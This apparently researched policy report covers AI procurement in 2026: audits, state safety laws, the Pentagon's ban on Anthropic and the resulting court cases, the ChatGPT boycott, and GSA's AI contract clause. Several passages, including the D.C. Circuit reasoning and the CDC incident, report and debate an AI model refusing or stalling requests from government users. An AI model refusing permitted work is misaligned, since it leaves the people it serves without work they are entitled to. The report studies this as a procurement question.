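*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that could detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. Such audits would fill the largest gap in the Index, whose reviewers see mainly what companies choose to publish. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had paid some of their outside testers.

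Buyers can ask for an audit, but they have limited power to get one. A developer with plenty of other customers can refuse, and one customer has no right to inspect its confidential records. A purchase contract also normally covers only the model the customer uses, while some of the greatest dangers may come from models that a developer uses internally for months before selling them, or never sells. Governments can require access to those models much more easily than a hospital or a bank can.

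Three American states have begun to do parts of this. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes a published promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make weaker promises, such as "we may pause," which they cannot violate.

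New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

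A buyer can use some of this evidence today. It can read the frameworks that California requires, compare old and new versions, and check them against individual criteria from Stelling and colleagues' study. It can use the Index to rule out companies with very low grades, as long as it does not treat a difference of a few hundredths as meaningful. Incident reports are harder to use because developers send them to state officials, not to customers. To get them, a buyer can require in its contract that the supplier send it a copy of each report, with security details removed.

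The Illinois audits are at least a year away, and nobody knows yet how thorough they will be. A buyer that commits now could still require its suppliers to share each audit when it is completed, and schedule a review for late 2028 to decide whether audit results should replace the grades.

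## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

At the end of February 2026 the US military decided to stop buying from Anthropic because the company would not let it use the AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, and some consumers gave up ChatGPT in protest. Both the military and these consumers were reacting to what a company would let the military do with its models. Only one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index covers that subject.

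### From a $200 million contract to a ban

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules let military customers use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds a target and attacks it without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

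That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

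Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

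The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though as the head of a competing company he was not a neutral judge.

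Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. But Anthropic told the court that the ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because companies that worked for the government might leave too. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Most of the Pentagon's power over Anthropic therefore came from its influence over other buyers, but this pressure did not make Anthropic drop the two limits.

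### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. The California court ruled for Anthropic, and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled for the Pentagon.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
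| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin held that section 3252 was about covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty. The ruling also struck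 down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The 2018 law defines the risk more broadly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority decided that this could count as manipulating a product even if Anthropic meant well, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but this made little difference because the Pentagon would need newer versions, which Anthropic would also train.

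Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", read alongside words such as "sabotage", means a deliberate and deceptive act. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about that, the ruling gives AI developers a reason not to set limits on military use.

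The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, and Michael's memorandum gives each some support. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

The majority and Lin also drew different lessons from two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave it little weight because Anthropic took no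 action to stop that use, and before the ban Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

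### The Pentagon's case as a buyer

An army has good reason to reject a tool that might refuse to work in the middle of an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Even if Anthropic always said yes, a commander under attack would not want to depend on that call.

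The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government, argued that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It said that a company that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage (AFPI).

Anthropic could reply that its two limits were only terms in a contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical way to enforce the limits. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. These facts make a sudden shutdown unlikely, but they don't address the simpler objection that a buyer should not have to break a contract to use a product as it sees fit. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

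Nobody contested the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude itself. The dispute was about how far it could restrict its contractors. The D.C. Circuit allowed it to forbid them to use Claude in work for the military. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding them to deal with Anthropic at all, a ban Lin called a "secondary boycott".

The sample AI pledge resembles the second option, because it covers both an excluded developer's model and software built on it. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. A hospital could make the same argument for a broad pledge. But it has no national security law to rely on, so it would have to write the rule into its contracts, and its suppliers could refuse. A hospital that copied Hegseth's third option would demand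 that its software suppliers stop dealing with a developer even for their other customers, which would cost the suppliers far more and make them more likely to give up the hospital's business.

Lin's ruling suggests that a public agency, such as a city, could also get into legal trouble over free speech if it excluded a developer for what the company says about AI policy. The AI Safety Index gives companies some credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence, so a city that required a minimum grade would partly be rewarding speech. A criterion about conduct, such as an annual outside audit, would be legally safer.

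The Pentagon's rule was easy to apply, because a supplier either accepted the term or did not. But the ban had no review date, and the government soon had reason to want exceptions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defending computer networks. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos that month. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Government buyers apparently found it hard to give up a more capable model, even from a company their leaders had called a threat.

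### How fast did buyers switch?

Consumers could leave ChatGPT in minutes. The app-analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal. American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Friday's increase probably owed more to the news about Anthropic than to anger at OpenAI, which announced its deal late that day.

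Percentages like these make a small protest look large. If 10,000 Americans removed the ChatGPT app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would mean 39,500 removals, which is tiny compared with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users worldwide. People who delete the app may also keep paying for their accounts or using the website.

The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed 2.5 million participants, but this was their own count, and joining did not necessarily mean cancelling a subscription. Even if every participant was a real user who left for good, they made up only about one in 360 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The lost revenue is harder to estimate. OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month if all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month, but only $2.5 million if one in 20 had.

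ChatGPT was already losing market share to rivals before the Pentagon dispute, so any fall in its share during 2026 reflects both that trend and the boycott. To separate them, we would need to know how much faster ChatGPT lost users after 27 February than it would have without the boycott, and how many of those who left came back. We can't tell from one weekend's figures whether the boycott still had an effect by autumn 2026 or whether the anger faded within a month.

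Government offices switched away from Anthropic at very different speeds. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into its own systems and those of its contractors, gave itself about six months to switch. Some contractors faced a similar task, and after the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

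Whether buyers should wait before committing depends partly on how easily they can leave later. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals loses little by waiting, because leaving later will be just as easy as leaving now. An organisation that builds a model into its own programs risks lock-in, so it has more reason to settle its conditions before it starts.

### Did any company change its terms?

Within days of announcing its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company should not have rushed it and said OpenAI would add wording to the contract. The new wording rules out intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow.

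This is some evidence that a public outcry can get a quick concession from an AI company, at least when the company gives up little by making it. OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer. But the boycott was only one source of pressure. Journalists and competitors had criticised the deal, and some OpenAI employees later joined Google employees in filing a brief in support of Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the lost users mattered. The word "intentional" also leaves room for argument about what the contract forbids.

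Anthropic kept its two limits, although it stood to lose far more than OpenAI did. It told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A buyer who hopes to change a company's behaviour should therefore consider what the company thinks it would be giving up, as well as how much money is involved.

In the 2024 online argument about boycotting ChatGPT, the participant who thought a boycott would hurt users more than the company assumed that users would have to accept a worse product. By early 2026 this was no longer true for many users, since Anthropic had the best model on the freelance test. Users also had some influence, because so many left on the same weekend for a reason that OpenAI could identify.

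The participant who wanted a short boycott with a list of grievances has a stronger case after 2026. QuitGPT had begun before the Pentagon deal, over other complaints about OpenAI, so a company that wanted those customers back could not easily tell whether a better contract with the Pentagon would satisfy them.

### Military limits and putting safety first

Anthropic's refusal meets part of the definition of a safety-prioritising company, because it accepted a large cost to prevent uses it considered dangerous. But a company that restricts what soldiers do with its models can still be careless about testing them or guarding them against theft, and one that supplies every lawful military use could still delay a model it could not control. Many people would also object to autonomous weapons that worked perfectly, so the issue is partly about war and not only about AI safety.

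On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. A customer who moved to Claude that weekend therefore rewarded the company for keeping one kind of limit just after it had dropped another. Anthropic also did not oppose military work in general.

The boycott also conflicted with the ratings of OpenAI. The edition of the Index current at the time ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind, so someone who left ChatGPT for Google's Gemini moved to a company with a lower grade. Hegseth had said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that never raised Anthropic's concerns, so a customer who switched to one of them in protest may not have found stricter military limits either.

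A buyer who cares about military use could, for example, require suppliers to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. That criterion might not last, because part of Amodei's objection was that such weapons are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Better models could remove that objection within a few years, and a company that shared it in 2026 might then drop its prohibition without changing its principles. Better models would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance, however, because they could be used to watch more people.

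## The US government's AI contract clause of October 2026

One week after Hegseth cut off Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) published its own draft terms for buying AI. GSA, which ordered the airbag cars in the 1980s, handles most of the federal government's technology purchases. Suppliers and civil liberties groups objected to the draft, and GSA rewrote it twice before the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

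The clause applies when an agency buys a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or a product that relies heavily on one, and the model handles government data. It does not cover AI that contractors use only inside their own businesses, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts that agencies across the government can use. Suppliers can't easily refuse such a change. While GSA was still drafting the clause, the law firm Bradley (2026) warned that GSA rarely makes exceptions and can decline to extend the contract of a company that doesn't accept.

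### Notice, testing and suspension

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model's answers more biased or less truthful, worsens its performance, or weakens its guardrails, the limits meant to stop it from doing harm. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects.

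Zava points out that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency does not get advance warning. Suppose a developer updates a model on 1 December and the new version is more willing to help with a cyberattack. If the contractor notices on 20 December, it has until 27 December to tell the agency, which by then will have used the new version for 26 days. A contractor that never tests the model may never notice the change, and so would not have to report it.

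The government can partly close this gap by testing the model itself. It may run automated tests on the system its staff use, checking for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not require it to show suppliers the tests, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. But the right to test is of little use to an agency that has no tests, and Royall found that public agencies lacked tests suited to their own uses.

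An agency that is unhappy with a model may stop using it "at any time". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft had allowed a suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". A suspension could cost a supplier money immediately, because some agencies pay only for what they use. Under a GSA agreement, for example, agencies pay for Claude by the amount of text it processes, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

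Agencies can also end a contract if the supplier breaks its terms. The supplier may then have to help pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. For a $2 million order, the limit is $500,000.

Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Most of the clause is about protecting government data, so most reports will probably be about data too. A supplier does not violate the clause just because its model behaves dangerously.

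When a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. Agencies will often need this trial period. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that at the end of November it would retire the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would then be about 14 months old. A contract lasting several years could easily outlast three or four models.

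### What suppliers don't have to do

A supplier can meet all of these terms without putting safety first. The March draft did not require developers to publish a safety framework, test models for dangerous abilities before release or guard them against theft. The later changes that Wiley and Will describe added no such requirement. The closest requirement in the draft was that contractors hand over, on request, existing documents such as system cards, in which developers describe their models and how they tested them.

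Suppose a developer closes the team that checks whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has nothing to report under the clause as long as the model it already sells to an agency works as well as before. If it instead delayed the next model until the team had finished its checks, it would gain nothing under the clause.

GSA was willing to consider who made a model, but it looked at the developer's nationality rather than its safety practices. The March draft banned foreign AI. In June GSA replaced the ban with a risk-based check on foreign ownership, and PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the change. A condition on the developer's safety practices would have been harder to write, but GSA's rules on foreign control show that a federal contract can include conditions on the company as well as the product.

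The final clause also places no obligations on some developers. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer never handles the agency's data and so does not count as a subcontractor. This makes sense in a rule about protecting data, but it leaves out the company that matters most to a buyer who cares about how the developer behaves.

### What changed between March and October

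GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March and meant to add it to contracts that spring. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, GSA postponed the change after companies asked for more time to comment. GSA issued a second draft on 17 June and the final text at the end of September.

The most disputed part of the March draft gave the government a licence to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the term the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. It also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that a lawful use could still violate public expectations about privacy and policing, and that the term could override a supplier's guardrails. MacKenzie reports in *ARI warns GSA* that the Business Software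 Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also opposed the wording. Four civil liberties and democracy groups opposed it as well, arguing that developers would struggle to comply because training and safety rules stop their models from doing many lawful things.

For example, a model might refuse to tell anyone how to make a nerve agent, even a government chemist with a good reason to ask. The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, but it left unclear whether they could keep such refusals. A developer with more precautions than its competitors would have had more trouble complying, so the draft could have penalised the suppliers that a safety purchasing commitment is meant to reward.

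GSA pulled back from the licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The mistake had lasted 103 days and was easy to undo because GSA had not yet put the draft into contracts. This is a good argument for publishing a criterion and inviting objections before committing to it, a process that need not take long.

GSA had less freedom to change the language on bias, because in July 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft therefore required models to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Compliance with this requirement is hard to check, because two officials could easily disagree about whether an answer on affirmative action is neutral.

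*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the June draft dropped the example. The final clause dropped the list of principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and indicate when the evidence is uncertain. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah", but noted that GSA was limited in what it could do while the president's order was in force.

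Some of the old language remains. Contractors must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret this phrase very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure a supplier politically, though less easily than under the earlier drafts (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Because the criterion came from the president, GSA could soften it but not abandon it. A company that signed the sample pledge would also depend on someone else's criterion, since it can't rewrite the EU Code.

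Another argument was about companies that sell models made by others. The June draft would have extended the rules to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing among other things that the agency had no authority to impose one across the government. Because it offers other companies' models on its platform, Palantir also objected to being held responsible for models it did not control. Nvidia, by contrast, worried that the rule would bind publishers of open models who never see government data. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, including those from Palantir and Nvidia (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

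GSA largely accepted Nvidia's view that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It conceded less to Palantir. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it now has to use only its "best efforts" when vetting AI subcontractors.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
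| "Unbiased AI principles" | Full list, with diversity policies as an example of dogma | List without the example | No list, but some documents and tests remain |
| Supplier's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Responsibility along the supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Rules extend to companies by role | Rules extend to subcontractors that handle government data |
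| Foreign AI | Banned | Check based on risk | Conditions remain, with an exception for fully open models |

GSA wrote three versions in under seven months, whereas GOSIP's managers took 12 to 18 months for each revision and never removed a protocol. But GSA was mostly responding to lawyers, suppliers and campaigners, not to new AI abilities. The terms closest to safety hardly changed. The March draft already had the seven-day notice, the government's right to run tests, and the 30-day and 15-day trial periods.

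Those terms could stay the same because they don't mention a particular model or test score. Anthropic released Fable 5 while GSA was still drafting the clause and Fable 5.2 three weeks after it took effect, and neither release made the seven-day notice obsolete.

GSA adjusted one term to fit how AI agents work. The March draft required a system to summarise the steps between a request and its answer, and to give reasons for some of its choices. According to Zava, the final clause requires the supplier to summarise only the steps that the system performs and records, and GSA warns in the text that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency that treated the summary as an explanation could have trusted an agent for the wrong reasons.

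### A temporary rule with no end date

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. This let GSA use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking, the slower process for making a lasting regulation. The deviation remains in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment.

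The deviation works partly like a review clause, because GSA has said it will re-examine the terms through rulemaking and can change or drop them in the meantime. But GSA has not said when the rulemaking will start. If it never starts, a temporary rule could last for years without anyone having to decide whether it still makes sense. GSA could have prevented this by making the clause expire after, say, 18 months unless renewed. But suppliers who disliked the clause might then have put off expensive changes, hoping it would lapse.

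Changing the rule does not automatically change contracts that agencies have already signed. GSA (2026) explained in an April memo that new terms apply to new contracts from the date the terms take effect, while contracting officers decide whether existing contracts need them. Two agencies could therefore use the same model under different rules. A hospital that plans to update its own criterion should state in each contract how it will send the supplier a new version and how long the supplier will have to comply.

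By early December the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short to show whether suppliers had become more careful. The clause had not driven away every leading developer. On 27 October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, which offered agencies a 40% discount. The deal extended an older one, so it does not prove that Anthropic liked the new terms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

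### A safety review before the sale

In May 2026, between GSA's first two drafts, ARI proposed requiring frontier AI companies to pass safety reviews before selling to the government. This would be much closer to a safety purchasing commitment than GSA's clause, which lets a developer win a contract first and report problems later.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so the rule would cover a small group directly. It could still protect people outside the government if those companies sold the same reviewed model to everyone, as many computer makers did with the operating systems they submitted for C2 ratings. It would do less about models that companies only use internally, unless the review also covered how they manage those models.

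Reviewing each new model would delay agencies' access to it. If each review took three months, agencies would have received Fable 5, released in June, in September, and would have to wait until February for Fable 5.2, released in November. An agency that needed the newer model to defend its networks would press for an exemption, much as parts of the government wanted Mythos despite the ban on Anthropic. Reviewing a company's safety practices once a year, with a short test for each new model, would avoid most of the delay.

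The reviewers would also need to decide what counts as passing. If they asked only whether a developer had a safety framework, every leading company could pass without changing anything. If they judged whether the framework was good enough, they would face the same disagreements as the experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index. GSA's clause includes no such review, so the proposal has not yet given suppliers a reason to change.

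### Local governments buying together

American local governments have taken a different approach, because few of them could make a frontier AI company submit to a review. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could make the same demands of vendors. Its members share contract templates and a standard form, the AI FactSheet, on which vendors describe a product's purpose, training data, performance and likely failures.

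A shared form saves work for buyers and vendors. If 50 cities each wrote their own questionnaire and a vendor needed 20 hours to answer one, answering them all would take 1,000 hours, and the vendor might skip the smaller cities. With one form, it could spend 20 hours, plus a little more for each city's specific requirements. The cities could also compare vendors' answers, which is difficult when everyone asks different questions.

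The coalition's influence depends on what its members do with the answers. Each agency signs its own contracts, and an agency that badly wants a product can accept a half-completed form, which teaches the vendor that the form is optional. Vendors would find it much harder to ignore a shared minimum condition, such as all members refusing any product without published error rates.

The form mainly covers product safety, and many vendors who fill it in build on another company's model. A firm that sells software for drafting police reports can measure how often its product gets a name wrong, but it may know little about how the underlying model's developer guards against theft. Cities could ask the firm to name that developer and pass on its safety framework. Even then, a completed form would show only that a vendor had disclosed something. Coalition members could compare the error rates on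 a product's forms from year to year to find out whether the coalition changes what vendors do.
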